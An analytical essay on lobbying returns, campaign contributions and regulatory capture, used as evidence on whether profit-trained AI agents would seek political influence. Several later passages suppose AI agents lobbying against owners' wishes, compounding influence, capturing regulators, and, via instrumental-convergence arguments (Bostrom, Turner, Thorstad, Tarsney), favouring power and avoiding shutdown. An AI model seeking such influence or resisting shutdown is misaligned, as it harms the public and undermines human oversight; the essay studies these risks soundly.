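The $13.70 is a rough figure. At $200 per vote it would be about $27. The calculation assumes that all 4 million people would vote according to the subsidy, which makes the return look too low, and that there would be no subsidy without the lobby, which makes it look too high. Still, there is some evidence that votes substitute for money. An industry's campaign giving in a congressional district rises with the number of people it employs there, up to about 18,000, and then falls. When Bombardini and Trebbi simulated their model, donations earned an average of 10% to 20% a year, far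 less than the returns behind Tullock's puzzle.

The simple division also leaves out lobbying, on which interest groups spent about ten times as much as on PAC contributions at the time. If agribusiness spent in the same ratio, including lobbying reduces the $6,000 to about $540, even before accounting for votes.

Some corporate charity may also belong in the total. Bertrand et al. (2020), in *Tax Exempt Lobbying*, present evidence that companies use their charitable foundations to please politicians who matter to their profits. In 1998, 15 big corporations gave $1.6 billion to charity and $16 million to political campaigns, so if 1% of the charity had a political purpose, that amount would equal their campaign giving.

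### Whether contributions change what politicians do

Choosing a better denominator still does not show that contributions cause anything. Most early researchers looked for an effect in roll-call votes, the recorded votes that members of Congress cast on bills. Ansolabehere and colleagues surveyed nearly 40 such studies. In about three out of four tests, contributions had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor's position.

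They also ran their own test on the House from 1978 to 1994, using the US Chamber of Commerce's score out of 100 for how each member votes on its positions. In the simplest version, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs moved a member's score by at most 2 points, while a change of party moved it by more than 30. When they compared each member only with the same member in other years, the effect of money disappeared.

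Floor votes may be the wrong place to look for lobbying's influence, though. Overby (2014) noted for NPR that lobbyists are likely to have the most impact while Congress is still drafting a bill. A favour at that stage doesn't show up in roll-call votes, but it should raise the firm's expected profits and therefore its share price.

Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch (2020) looked for such a rise. As they explain in the Cato Institute's *Quid Pro Quo*, they collected data on nearly 19,000 elections and nearly 3,000 firms, and focused on very close races in which a firm had given to only one candidate. Luck largely decides such races, so firms that backed a narrow winner should otherwise resemble firms that backed a narrow loser. After the election, the two groups' shares performed almost identically. The same was true for Senate and governors' races taken separately, for large and small firms, and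 for elections before and after *Citizens United*. In a second test, they followed betting odds through 119 Senate campaigns and found no significant rise in a firm's shares as its candidate's chances improved.

This is weaker evidence against high returns than it sounds. According to Kellogg Insight's *When Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence?* (2017), a win raised the firm's value by an average of 0.05%, which could easily be chance. But the median firm was worth about $1 billion and gave only $3,750 to candidates per election cycle, so a 0.05% gain, taken at face value, is $500,000, or $133 per $1 given. Fowler and colleagues can rule out only gains above 0.3% of a firm's value, or $3 million for the median firm. A benefit of $2 per $1 would have changed its share price by less than a thousandth of 1%, which is far too little for them to detect. Their study shows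 that contributions rarely buy anything big by a large firm's standards, but not whether they are a good use of the money.

Akey (2013), in *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, used a similar design and got a very different answer. In close special elections to Congress, which fill seats vacated between regular elections, firms that had backed the winner did better than firms that had backed the loser by 1.7% to 6.8% of their equity value. Even the low end is more than five times the largest effect that Fowler and colleagues consider possible. Investors' reactions are easier to read in special elections because voters decide little else at the time. But special elections are rare, and it is hard to believe that one friendly member of Congress is worth $17 million to a $1 billion company that gives a few thousand dollars. The larger sample used by Fowler and colleagues probably deserves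 more weight.

Contributions may buy more outside the United States. *The Spoils of Victory* (Boas, Hidalgo and Richardson, 2015) found that public works firms in Brazil that backed a winning candidate for federal deputy from the ruling Workers' Party could expect extra contracts worth at least 14 times their contributions. At a 10% profit margin, that would be at least $1.40 in profit per $1 contributed. *The Economic Returns of Firms' Political Connections* (Braga de Melo and Pinho Neto, 2026) likewise found that firms with ties to the winner of a close mayoral race were more likely to get contracts, and got larger ones. Boas and colleagues suggest that corporate money has more influence in newer democracies because individuals there give less.

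### Politically active firms that do worse

Several studies find that political spending is associated with losses. *Corporate Political Donations* (Aggarwal, Meschke and Wang, 2012) examined 1,381 listed US firms that gave company money to national parties and political groups between 1991 and 2004. An extra $10,000 of donations was associated with a share return 0.074 percentage points lower the following year. For the median donor, worth $1.8 billion, that is a loss of $1.33 million, or $133 per $1 donated. By coincidence, the median firm in the election study gained $133 per $1.

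A $10,000 donation cannot plausibly destroy $1.33 million by itself. Aggarwal and colleagues see donations as a symptom of a wider agency problem, in which managers use the owners' money for their own ends. The donors tended to be large, slow-growing firms with plenty of spare cash. They bought more companies than other firms, and investors viewed those purchases less favourably. Among the 20 largest donors, the chief executive and the company tended to favour the same party in their giving (a correlation of 0.75). Executives may have been spending company money on their own politics, but they may also have been giving their own money to help the company.

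Hadani and Schuler (2013), in *In search of El Dorado*, found a similar pattern among 943 firms in the S&P 1500 share index from 1998 to 2008. Firms that invested more in politics had worse market performance, except in regulated industries, where the link was positive. Hadani said in Insurance Journal's *Big Corporate Political Spenders Often Worst Market Performers* (2012) that political activity makes financial sense only for regulated firms that keep investing in it for many years.

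*Corporate Politics, Governance, and Value Before and After Citizens United* (Coates, 2012) found that political activity among S&P 500 firms was associated with lower shareholder value in most industries. It found no association in regulated and government-dependent industries, where nearly every firm is politically active. During the recovery from the financial crisis after 2008, politically active firms gained 8% less in value, relative to their industries, than inactive ones.

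All of these findings are open to the selection problem, since firms may turn to politics because they are already in trouble. The consultancy Sonecon reviewed the studies in *Political Contributions and Their Effect on Shareholders* (2012) and concluded that they don't establish any harm to shareholders. Aggarwal and colleagues did, however, find similar losses when they used an instrumental variable. But Cooper, Gulen and Ovtchinnikov, in *Corporate Political Contributions and Stock Returns* (2008), found that firms that supported more candidates between 1979 and 2004 went on to earn higher returns. Because large samples point in both directions, the correlations are poor evidence that political spending makes firms richer or poorer.

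### Stock-market evidence for lobbying

Firms spend far more on lobbying than on contributions, so tests of lobbying matter more. *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby* examines a 2007 law that restricted lobbyists' gifts, made former officials wait longer before lobbying and required fuller disclosure. If lobbying is valuable, a law that hampers it should hurt firms that lobby. Shares in 482 firms that lobbied fell by about 0.7% relative to the market over the three days around the signing, and by up to 1.4% over 21 days. But after allowing for differences such as size and volatility, the study found no significant difference between firms that lobbied and firms that did not.

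The better evidence is that shares in the heaviest lobbyists fell furthest. Each extra 1% of assets that a firm spent on lobbying was associated with a further 1.94% fall in its shares over 11 days. For a firm whose shares are worth as much as its assets, that is roughly $2 of lost value per $1 of annual lobbying. But the timing is hard to explain. The Senate had passed the bill in January and the House at the end of July, and shares did not move significantly around either vote. Investors should have had little left to learn by the time the president signed it in September.

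In *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Contributions*, Ansolabehere, Snyder and Ueda ran a comparable test on contributions. Key decisions on campaign finance rules affected hundreds of millions of dollars of corporate giving but had no apparent effect on the value of the firms that gave heavily.

Long-run returns show a larger effect. Grotteria (2023), in *Follow the Money*, sorted firms that lobbied between 1999 and 2018 into five groups by lobbying spending relative to assets. Shares in the top group returned about 6 percentage points a year more than those in the bottom group, or nearly 8 after adjusting for their exposure to market swings.

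Grotteria reads this gap as pay for political risk rather than as the profit from influence. When investors know that a firm profits from its influence, they bid up its shares until the price reflects the benefit. Anyone who buys after that should earn no more than on other shares of equal risk, so a gap that lasts for two decades suggests that investors want to be paid for bearing extra risk. In Grotteria's model, firms compete for government contracts in a winner-take-all contest. The winner earns high profits but may not stay on top for long, and a tax rise or a price control could arrive during its few good years. The heaviest lobbyists did depend more on the government, with federal contracts averaging 11% of revenue in the top group and 0.2% in the bottom one.

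Leippold, Sautner and Yu (2024), in *Corporate Climate Lobbying*, favour the same explanation for firms that lobby against climate policy. A one-standard-deviation increase in such lobbying was associated with returns 4.33% a year higher, but not with better-than-expected earnings. If the lobbying had kept winning more than investors expected, earnings should have beaten expectations too. These firms' shares also rose when the Waxman–Markey bill lost a key Republican senator's support in 2010, and fell when Democrats announced the Inflation Reduction Act in 2022. These price changes show that the firms had a lot at stake, but not that their lobbying affected either outcome.

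If Grotteria is right, lobbying costs firms more than they report, because it makes them riskier and investors demand higher returns from riskier firms. This would help explain why firms lobby so little. An agent trained to maximise expected profit would ignore that cost unless its developers built it into the reward, because expected profit isn't adjusted for risk. The agent might therefore lobby when a firm's shareholders would prefer that it didn't.

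### Why the spending stays low

Rival lobbies partly cancel each other out. According to Bombardini and Trebbi, this happens to 40% of the money in Kang's model of energy lobbying, which is too little to reduce a return of thousands of dollars to an ordinary one. Rivalry also fails to explain low spending, because when money strongly affects the outcome, having an opponent gives a firm reason to spend more. Rivalry is still consistent with the premise that firms seek influence because it is profitable. Each firm may be right to lobby given that its rivals do, even if all of them would be better off stopping, and the same would be true of an agent with rivals.

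Another possibility is that money buys access rather than votes, as lobbyists and legislators generally told Overby. One estimate from 1986 was that an hour with a legislator cost about $10,000. If so, any gain depends on what the lobbyist says in the meeting, and a return calculated on contributions alone means very little. Firms may still seek access because it is profitable.

Politicians can also raise money from other sources. In 2000, individuals supplied about $2.4 billion of the $3 billion raised, in contributions that averaged $115. Ansolabehere and colleagues argue that this leaves interest groups with little leverage, so they "get only a little" and give only a little. Some economic models instead predict that politicians will compete for one firm's support and sell it favours cheaply. Ansolabehere (2013), in *What Is the Place of Corporate Money in Democratic Politics?*, doubts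 this because other firms would notice the bargain and join in. The leverage argument was stronger before super PACs, which let a few donors supply a large share of the money in a race. Where it holds, firms can still profit from influence, but only on a small scale.

Political deals are also hard to enforce. *Political Quid Pro Quo Agreements* (Großer, Reuben and Tymula, 2013) reports a laboratory experiment in which a firm could try to win favours from election candidates. When the firm and candidates dealt only once, the firm never gained influence. With repeated dealings, it succeeded in about 40% of groups, and even then its spending did not always pay. If real politics works this way, an AI agent that approaches an official only once should expect to get nothing.

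The fixed cost of setting up a political operation explains why many firms stay out of politics. This is consistent with the premise, since a firm with little at stake is right not to pay that cost. But the fixed cost does not explain why firms that already have a PAC give $1,400 when they could give $10,000.

The premise is weakest if managers are spending on their own politics. Ansolabehere and colleagues argue that most campaign giving is consumption: people donate because they care about politics or enjoy taking part. In governors' races from 1976 to 2000, campaign spending rose with personal income. State government spending, a rough measure of what donors stood to gain, made no difference after controlling for income. The 94 top executives they studied gave about 0.05% of their pay to politics, close to the 0.04% of national income that went to campaigns overall.

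Executives can benefit from politics in ways their shareholders cannot. Coates found that 11% of those who were chief executives in 2000 and had retired by 2011 went on to hold political positions. Sobel and Graefe-Anderson, in *The Relationship between Political Connections and the Financial Performance of Industries*, found that corporate political activity is associated with higher executive pay but not reliably with better company performance.

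Business interests affect executives' giving, but apparently not by much. *Influence-Seeking in U.S. Corporate Elites' Campaign Contribution Behavior* tracks donations to members of Congress by 401,557 leaders of 14,807 companies from 1999 to 2018. These leaders gave 11% more to a politician who joined a committee that dealt with their company's business. The study estimates that the wish for influence added only $20 million to their donations over the whole period, or about $1,350 per company.

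To the extent that managers spend on politics for their own enjoyment, their spending is not a precedent for an AI agent trained on profit, which would gain nothing from an ambassadorship, for example. The precedent of campaign contributions should probably be discounted heavily for this reason, since most of the evidence that managers spend for enjoyment comes from contributions. The discount for lobbying is probably smaller, because executives might well enjoy dinner with a senator, but few would pay a law firm to argue about depreciation schedules for their own enjoyment.

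## Whether influence pays for organisations with different goals

Nearly all estimates of the return on lobbying are for firms, which share the goal of profit. The argument about AI agents depends on influence paying in any line of business. The thesis of instrumental convergence is broader and depends on influence being useful to agents with almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual statement of the thesis in 2012. He argued that some things would help an agent succeed across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

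Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that this conflates two claims. A thing may help with many goals (Goal Realization) without many agents pursuing it (Goal Pursuit), because agents usually have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others to one. Thorstad could use more money but would not rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught, out of concern for other people and the rule of law. Arguments that AI could end human control need the still stronger claim that many agents would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded (Catastrophic Goal Pursuit).

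If influence is useful whatever the goal, organisations with very different aims should gain from it. If organisations also seek what is useful to them, most of those that stand to gain from influence should be trying to get it. Lobbying offers a way to check both predictions.

### Who lobbies besides firms

McCarty and Shahshahani (2021), in *Economic Concentration and Political Advocacy, 1999-2017*, sorted by hand the 42,066 clients for whom someone lobbied the US federal government in those years. The clients included cities, foreign governments, United Nations bodies, charities, school districts, sports leagues and the US Association of Reptile Keepers.

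| Type of client | Number | Spending, 1999–2017 | Spending per client (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| For-profit firms | 24,879 | $35.28 billion | 0.99 |
| Associations of organisations | 4,959 | $13.41 billion | 1.88 |
| Government bodies | 4,567 | $3.65 billion | 0.56 |
| – of which state universities | 577 | $0.68 billion | 0.83 |
| – of which Native American nations | 423 | $0.44 billion | 0.73 |
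| Labour unions | 161 | $0.70 billion | 3.03 |
| Individuals | 646 | $0.06 billion | 0.07 |

Many kinds of organisation lobby, but most of the money comes from business. Firms and associations account for about four-fifths of the $60.4 billion total, and many of the associations are trade bodies, which are non-profit only in the legal sense. McCarty and Shahshahani also listed the top ten spenders in each year and the top twenty overall. Only two organisations on those lists were neither businesses nor advocates for business: AARP, which represents older Americans and spent $269 million, and the American Medical Association, which spent $336 million. McCarty and Shahshahani count the American Hospital Association ($312 million) on the business side, although many American hospitals are charities.

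Some of these clients are better evidence than others. A gun-rights group wants particular laws for their own sake, and much the same is true of a union seeking a new labour law, so their lobbying does not show that influence helps with other goals. Cities, hospitals and universities are better evidence, because supplying water, treating patients and teaching students are not political aims. But these bodies often want money from government, and money helps with almost any goal. Their lobbying may show only that organisations of all kinds will seek money from a government that has a lot to give away. That is a narrower claim than that influence is useful in general, but it would still apply to an AI agent that wants money.

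### Universities and earmarks

Universities are the best-studied case. An earmark is a grant that Congress writes into a spending bill for a named recipient, bypassing the peer review through which scientists normally compete for research money. Academic earmarks began in the late 1970s, when the president of Tufts University hired two lobbyists to help get funding for a centre on nutrition and ageing. The lobbyists then sold the same service to other universities. Earmarks grew from under $17 million in 1980 to nearly $1.7 billion in 2001. Universities' lobbying budgets also rose, from $23 million in 1998 to $62 million in 2003, according to figures from the Chronicle of Higher Education in Marginal Revolution's *Academic rent-seeking and direct appropriations* (2005).

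De Figueiredo and Silverman (2002) argue in *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying* that the returns to lobbying are easier to measure for university earmarks. Each earmark has a dollar value and a named recipient. Nearly all university lobbying is for earmarks, and US law bars universities from funding PACs, so few other tools of influence could distort the estimates. The paper estimates how earmarks varied with lobbying across 2,382 non-profit institutions from 1997 to 1999, after allowing for academic ranking, size, local population and the university's representatives in Congress.

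The return on a university's lobbying depended almost entirely on who represented it in Congress. Most earmark money passes through the House and Senate appropriations committees, which write the spending bills. For the average lobbying university with a senator on the Senate committee, $1 of lobbying brought $11 to $17 in earmarks in nearly every version of the estimate. With a member on the House committee, it brought $20 to $36. With neither, the return was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the published version of the study, de Figueiredo and Silverman (2006) estimated that 10% more lobbying led to 2.8% more earmarks for universities with a House committee member and 3.5% more for those with a Senate one. Universities with neither still gained little or nothing.

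A few changes in committee membership fit this pattern. After North Carolina lost its seat on the Senate committee in the 1998 election, its universities lobbied much more the next year but received half as much in earmarks. Arizona gained a seat, and its universities' earmarks rose 41% with no increase in lobbying. But Arkansas lost a seat and its earmarks went up. Because there are so few of these cases, the evidence comes mainly from the regression.

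Kang objects that de Figueiredo and Silverman implicitly assume that a university which does not lobby gets no earmarks, which would inflate the estimated return on lobbying. In fact, the averages in the 2002 version imply that about half of the earmarked money went to universities that reported no lobbying that year. But the objection seems weaker against that version's regression, which has a separate term for what a committee member secures for a local university whether or not it lobbies, roughly $80,000 to $145,000 per university. Kang also objects that the study ignores competition between universities. Lobbying can still benefit a university whose earmark comes out of another's, even if universities as a group gain nothing, but competition could distort the estimated size of that benefit.

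The case therefore supports the claim that influence is useful to organisations with different goals, provided that a university is represented on one of the right committees. It gives much weaker support to the claim that such organisations will pursue influence. Universities reported lobbying in only 423 of the 7,146 university-years in the data, or 6%, and most universities represented on one of the committees did not lobby at all. Perhaps many of them had no project worth an earmark and so lost nothing by not lobbying. The top research universities were also less likely to get earmarks, which de Figueiredo and Silverman take as a sign that such universities prefer to compete for grants. If so, they resemble Thorstad in the bank example, because they could use the money but would rather get it another way, although this preference is easier to hold when they tend to win the grants.

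### Firms that want opposite things

In Kang's energy data, rival businesses all lobbied. Of the 538 policies in the study, 167 drew lobbying both for and against. Oil and gas companies lobbied on 67% of the policies, renewable energy companies on 62%, coal on 50% and nuclear on 49%, even though policies that helped one industry often hurt another. Companies also lobbied on both sides of the Waxman–Markey climate bill.

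All these companies seek profit, so their experience can show whether influence is useful whatever the business, but not whether it is useful whatever the goal. They are also all in energy, a sector that depends heavily on government. Huneeus and Kim cover more industries, breaking down listed US firms by sector. From 1999 to 2017, an average of 23% of utilities lobbied in a given year, as did 22% of healthcare companies, 16% of manufacturers, 11% of retailers and 5% of firms in finance and insurance. Lobbying is more common where government is a big customer or regulator, but it occurs in every sector. This suggests that influence doesn't pay only in a few special trades. However, the share of listed firms that lobby is below a third in every sector.

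### Why most firms stay out

Across all sectors, an average of 11.8% of listed firms lobbied in a given year. If influence helps firms profit whatever their business, that leaves unexplained why most of them did not lobby.

Firms that lobby are much larger than the rest, and nearly all of them lobby again the next year. The usual explanation is a fixed cost of entry. Suppose that setting up a political operation costs a firm $1 million once, then brings in 0.1% of its sales each year after lobbyists' fees. A firm with $5 billion in sales gains $5 million a year and recovers the cost in about ten weeks. A firm with $100 million in sales gains $100,000 a year and needs ten years, so it will probably stay out. A firm that has already paid the $1 million cannot get it back by leaving, so it keeps lobbying as long as each year's benefit exceeds that year's bill, which would be true even for the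 $100 million firm.

Among firms that lobby, a firm with twice the sales spends about twice as much on lobbying. This would follow if a firm's stake in policy grows with its sales, as it does with a tax on revenue or a tariff on its products. A fixed cost of lobbying would not explain the pattern by itself.

Persistence alone is weak evidence of an entry cost, because a firm with a permanent interest in policy would lobby every year even if starting were free. *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying* (Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra, 2011) has a better test, based on the limit on the H-1B visas that US companies use to hire skilled foreign workers. When the legislation on the limit expired, companies that relied on these workers had a new reason to lobby. Most of those that took up the issue were already lobbying on other matters. Among firms that were already lobbying, the response depended on how much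 the visas mattered to the business, not on how much the firm had been spending on lobbying. This is what one would expect if starting to lobby costs more than continuing.

However, newcomers may be held back less by money than by not knowing which bills matter and whom to approach. In every sector that Huneeus and Kim list, the median lobbying firm spends only $30,000 to $60,000 a year, which almost any publicly traded company could afford. LSE's *The largest firms do the most lobbying and rarely stop once they begin* (2015) suggests that groups like the US Chamber of Commerce may exist partly because firms that find direct lobbying difficult can pay an association to do it. The Chamber spent $999 million on lobbying from 1999 to 2017, more than twice as much as any other client.

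Small organisations also seek influence. McCarty and Shahshahani found 646 individuals among the clients, many of them apparently small-business owners with a local problem. In Kang's data, the main renewable energy companies had about one-hundredth of the sales of the main oil and gas companies, but their coalition spent about one-fifth as much on lobbying. Size matters because larger organisations usually have more at stake. A small business whose survival depends on one licence may have more reason to lobby than a large chain of shoe shops, and an AI agent running that small business would have the same reason.

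Stakes do not fully explain how much organisations lobby either. In an average year, only 33 of the 100 US companies with the highest revenue were also among the 100 biggest spenders on lobbying, excluding associations. The biggest spenders also hardly change. Only 30 organisations filled the 190 places in the annual top tens from 1999 to 2017. Banks did not enter the top ten while Congress was rewriting financial regulation after the 2008 crash, and healthcare groups did not noticeably rise during the fight over the Affordable Care Act. The Chamber of Commerce and similar groups may have done much of the banks' lobbying for them, but the stability also fits the suspicion that some organisations lobby largely because they have always done so.

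### Whether size and influence feed each other

If large firms lobby more, and lobbying makes firms larger, a small lead in size or political influence could grow into dominance in both. The economist Luigi Zingales called this loop the "Medici vicious circle", after the Florentine banking family, and made it central to his political theory of the firm. An AI agent might enter the same loop by obtaining a minor favour and using the proceeds to buy bigger ones.

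Estimates for US firms suggest that lobbying and revenue reinforce each other, but that the effect soon fades. Huneeus and Kim found that 10% more lobbying leads to 3% more revenue. Since lobbying spending rises about one for one with sales, the extra revenue would lead to about 3% more lobbying, which would add another 0.9% to revenue. The next round would add 0.27%, and so on, for a total gain of 3% / (1 – 0.3), or about 4.3%. Growth would run away only if each round were at least as large as the one before, which would require an effect on revenue more than three times as strong.

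This calculation may overstate the strength of the loop because it treats both figures as stable causal effects. The link between sales and spending is only a correlation across firms, and Huneeus and Kim's revenue estimate may be too high. The loop could still matter more for some firms because of entry costs, since a firm that grows just enough to start lobbying gets a boost and then seldom stops.

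Mergers are one place to look for the loop. Under the one-for-one pattern, two firms that each have $1 billion in sales and spend $1 million on lobbying would spend $2 million after merging, the same total as before. Concentration therefore increases the total only if something else changes. One possibility is that it reduces free-riding. When ten firms would all benefit from a tariff, each is tempted to let the others pay for the lobbying, but a single dominant firm keeps most of the benefit and so has more reason to pay. A merger could also make a firm large enough to cover the cost of starting to lobby.

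McCarty and Shahshahani looked for a link between concentration in an industry, meaning the share of business held by a few firms, and concentration in its lobbying. Their preliminary results were mixed and did not suggest a strong one. Lobbying and market power also rose at different times. Lobbying more than doubled between 1999 and 2009, while the markup of prices over costs, a well-known measure of market power, was fairly flat. Markups then rose quickly while lobbying levelled off. The lack of a clear link is some evidence against a powerful loop in which market power and lobbying reinforce each other. But concentration is hard to interpret in lobbying, because firms that lobby on the same bill may all want the same thing, even if they compete for customers.

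### From usefulness to pursuit

The lobbying record supports Thorstad's usefulness claim best of the three, within limits. Universities and many kinds of business can gain from influence, but the gain depends on access and on having something at stake. The record gives weaker support to the pursuit claim, because organisations of almost every type lobby, but only a minority of firms or universities do so in any year. Entry costs and small stakes could explain much of this, even if the organisations that abstain have no scruples about lobbying.

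How far scruples would restrain an AI agent is a separate question. Thorstad puts some trust in the moral understanding of language models. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now several generations old, refused when asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, and gave sensible reasons. But a model's answer to a question is weak evidence of how it would act after long training that rewards profit and not restraint.

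Thorstad's criticism of the mathematical arguments is more persuasive. The best known of these arguments is a set of theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues from 2021. In a simple example, an agent can either shut down, which is a single final state, or enter a room from which it can reach several states. If each state is given a value and the values are then shuffled, the highest value will fall on a state reached through the room more often than on shutdown, because the room leads to more states. In this sense most possible goals favour staying on and keeping options open. Thorstad replies that an agent gets its particular values from training, not shuffling, so the number of shuffled versions that would be worse has little bearing on how likely the worse ones are. Thorstad adds that if designers replaced the shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states, such as counting different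 numbers of sheep, the same theorem would imply that most agents prefer to go there and never come back.

When an agent is known to be rewarded on profit, the corporate evidence bears directly on whether influence serves profit, so there is no need to reason about random goals. Random goals matter more if training on profit produces an agent that pursues a different goal, which is harder to rule out.

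Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of convergence for agents whose goals are unknown. He defines power as the range of outcomes, and of gambles over outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If one position offers everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first expands the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and will even take a small risk to reach it. Money and other general-purpose resources come closest to expanding the range in this way.

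Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all positions in a way that predicts which ones agents with unknown goals will choose. His example has four possible outcomes. In the first position, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the others with a one-in-three chance. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to one in two, leaving each of the others with a one-in-six chance. An agent that is happy with three of the outcomes and dreads the fourth should take the first position, where it can rule out the fourth and be sure of a good result. An agent that cares about only one outcome should take the second, which gives it a one-in-two chance of that outcome instead of one in three. No ranking of the two positions by power predicts both choices.

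Lobbying involves trade-offs of this kind. A company that is content with current law mostly wants to be able to block a few bad bills, while a start-up that needs a particular subsidy wants to be able to push one bill through. Either would have to buy that influence with money it could have spent on something else. Tarsney's results therefore do not predict that most organisations will lobby, so the low rate of participation does not refute them.

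Tarsney's results are more predictive for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome. Most goals would give the agent reason to seek that power, unless it already expected to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal in the attempt. In a world of many competing powers, where nobody can get close to total control, Tarsney thinks convergence may be little help in predicting what agents will do. All the lobbying evidence comes from a world like that. Even the Chamber of Commerce, with nearly $1 billion to spend, had to contend with unions, rival industries, two chambers of Congress and a president's veto. No firm or university in the data ever had a chance of total control, so neither their lobbying nor their restraint is evidence for or against Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

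## How to tell whether a regulator has been captured

Lobbying can be profitable without harming the public. When a university wins an earmark for a useful laboratory, the public may benefit too. Christiano worried more specifically that systems pursuing profit would capture regulators at the public's expense. Whether firms set a precedent for that depends on how often they capture regulators, and counting cases requires a way to tell capture from an industry getting a rule it likes.

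### Why an industry might want regulation

The modern theory of regulatory capture comes from the economist George Stigler, although his 1971 article, *The theory of economic regulation*, never uses that phrase (Carrigan and Coglianese, *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*). Many economists had assumed that governments regulate to protect the public, for example from monopolies. Stigler's doubts grew out of his work with Claire Friedland on electric utilities, which found no evidence that regulation had lowered consumers' prices (ProMarket, 2022). In the 1971 article, he argued that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation for themselves and are its main beneficiaries.

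A government can do things for an industry that no company can do for itself, because it can coerce. Stigler lists four favours an industry may seek: cash, limits on new competitors, measures against substitutes (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) and price controls. He expects industries to prefer limits on competitors over cash, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated US airlines, had not let in any new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

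Voters tolerate such favours because each of them loses so little. Stigler's main example is the oil import quotas of the time, which cost Americans $5 billion a year in higher prices, though $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as much. The cost was about $25 for each of 200 million Americans, whereas 100 companies sharing the $2.5 billion would each have gained $25 million. Few people would spend an evening reading about oil policy to save $25, but a company would spend a few million dollars to keep $25 million. A politician who opposed the quotas would therefore face determined opposition from the companies and get very little thanks from voters.

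To test the theory, Stigler looked at the weight limits that states put on trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks were taking freight from the railways mostly on short journeys, so the railways had most to fear in states where the average rail journey was short. Those states set stricter limits, while states with many trucks on farms set looser ones. These two factors and the quality of the roads together accounted for half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheeled trucks. But a legislature that cared only about protecting its roads would also have allowed heavier trucks on better roads, so part of the pattern fits the older view just as well. Stigler's evidence on the licensing of occupations was weaker, with more than half of the estimated effects statistically insignificant. A reassessment in ProMarket fifty years later lists five core weaknesses of the article, starting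 with overclaiming.

### Why regulators don't give the industry everything

In 1976 the economist Sam Peltzman turned Stigler's idea into a theory of compromise. The regulator in his model wants political support, which rises with the industry's profits and falls as consumer prices go up. Such a regulator will almost never grant the industry the price it most wants.

Suppose customers buy 100 units of a product when its price equals its cost, and one unit fewer for each dollar the firm charges above cost. A monopoly would add $50, sell 50 units and make $2,500. If the regulator limits the markup to $45, the firm sells 55 units and makes $2,475. The firm loses $25, and its customers gain $262.50. Near the monopoly price, a small price cut costs the firm very little and benefits consumers much more. Even a regulator who valued a dollar of profit five times as much as a dollar of consumer benefit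 would set the markup at about $44.

The regulator in the example is heavily biased, yet it refused the industry's preferred price and could cite that as proof of its independence. An agency's occasional rulings against an industry are therefore weak evidence that the industry has not captured it.

### Regulators who depend on the firm for facts

Stigler and Peltzman say little about how a regulator could serve an industry without the politicians who oversee it noticing. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, explain this by differences in what each party knows. In their model, Congress pays a monopoly to provide a service. The monopoly knows whether its technology is efficient, but Congress does not. An agency investigates for Congress and sometimes finds proof. It cannot forge evidence, but it can hide the proof and report that it found nothing.

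In a simplified example, a service costs a firm $80 million to provide with efficient technology and $100 million without it. If Congress doesn't know which technology the firm has, it must offer $100 million to be sure of getting the service, and an efficient firm keeps the extra $20 million. An official who disclosed proof of the firm's efficiency would cost it that $20 million, so the firm would pay up to that much to keep the proof hidden. But bribes are risky, and a lavish dinner is worth less to the official than it costs the firm. If each dollar of benefit to the official costs the firm $2, the official can get at most $10 million for keeping quiet.

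Congress could outbid the firm by offering the agency $10 million for damaging evidence. It could also weaken the firm's reason to buy silence by mostly reimbursing its actual costs instead of paying a fixed price, since an efficient firm would then have less to hide. But the firm would also have less reason to keep costs down. Laffont and Tirole conclude that the threat of capture leads governments to choose weaker incentives, and they compare visible collusion to the tip of an iceberg, with the rules that exist to prevent it making up the rest. On this view, the threat of capture can raise what the public pays even where no official has ever done a firm a favour.

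The model also departs from Stigler's account, in which influence goes to whoever will pay most for it. In the model, a group has more power when it benefits from Congress staying ignorant, because an agency can suppress a fact far more easily than it can invent one.

### A three-part test

With theories this flexible, almost any rule can look captured. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that scholars and journalists have diagnosed capture far too freely, and they propose that anyone who alleges it should do three things:

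1. State what the public interest requires, specifically enough that someone could show the statement to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry intended the shift, acted to bring it about, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

Carpenter and Moss warn mainly against inferring capture from the fact that an industry benefits, since every regulation makes somebody better off. Stigler had recommended nearly the opposite, writing that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects." Carpenter and Moss discuss the US limits on cotton dust in textile mills. Once the large mills had paid to comply, they stopped asking for changes, and the economist Kip Viscusi took this as a sign that they now valued the rule as a barrier to new competitors. But the rule may equally have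 survived because American laws are hard to change, or because the public liked it.

A rule can favor large firms and still be worth having. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives Peltzman's example of drug approval. Proving that a drug is safe and effective is expensive, and established companies can afford it much more easily than small ones. This would be capture only if the requirements were stricter than patient safety justifies and the large companies had helped make them so.

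An industry's motive to capture its regulator does not prove capture either, because nearly every industry has one. A prediction of capture is also not enough. Writers on capture have often quoted an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to try to abolish the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the older the commission got, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things." Carpenter and Moss observe that the letter is evidence of what Olney expected, not of what the commission later did.

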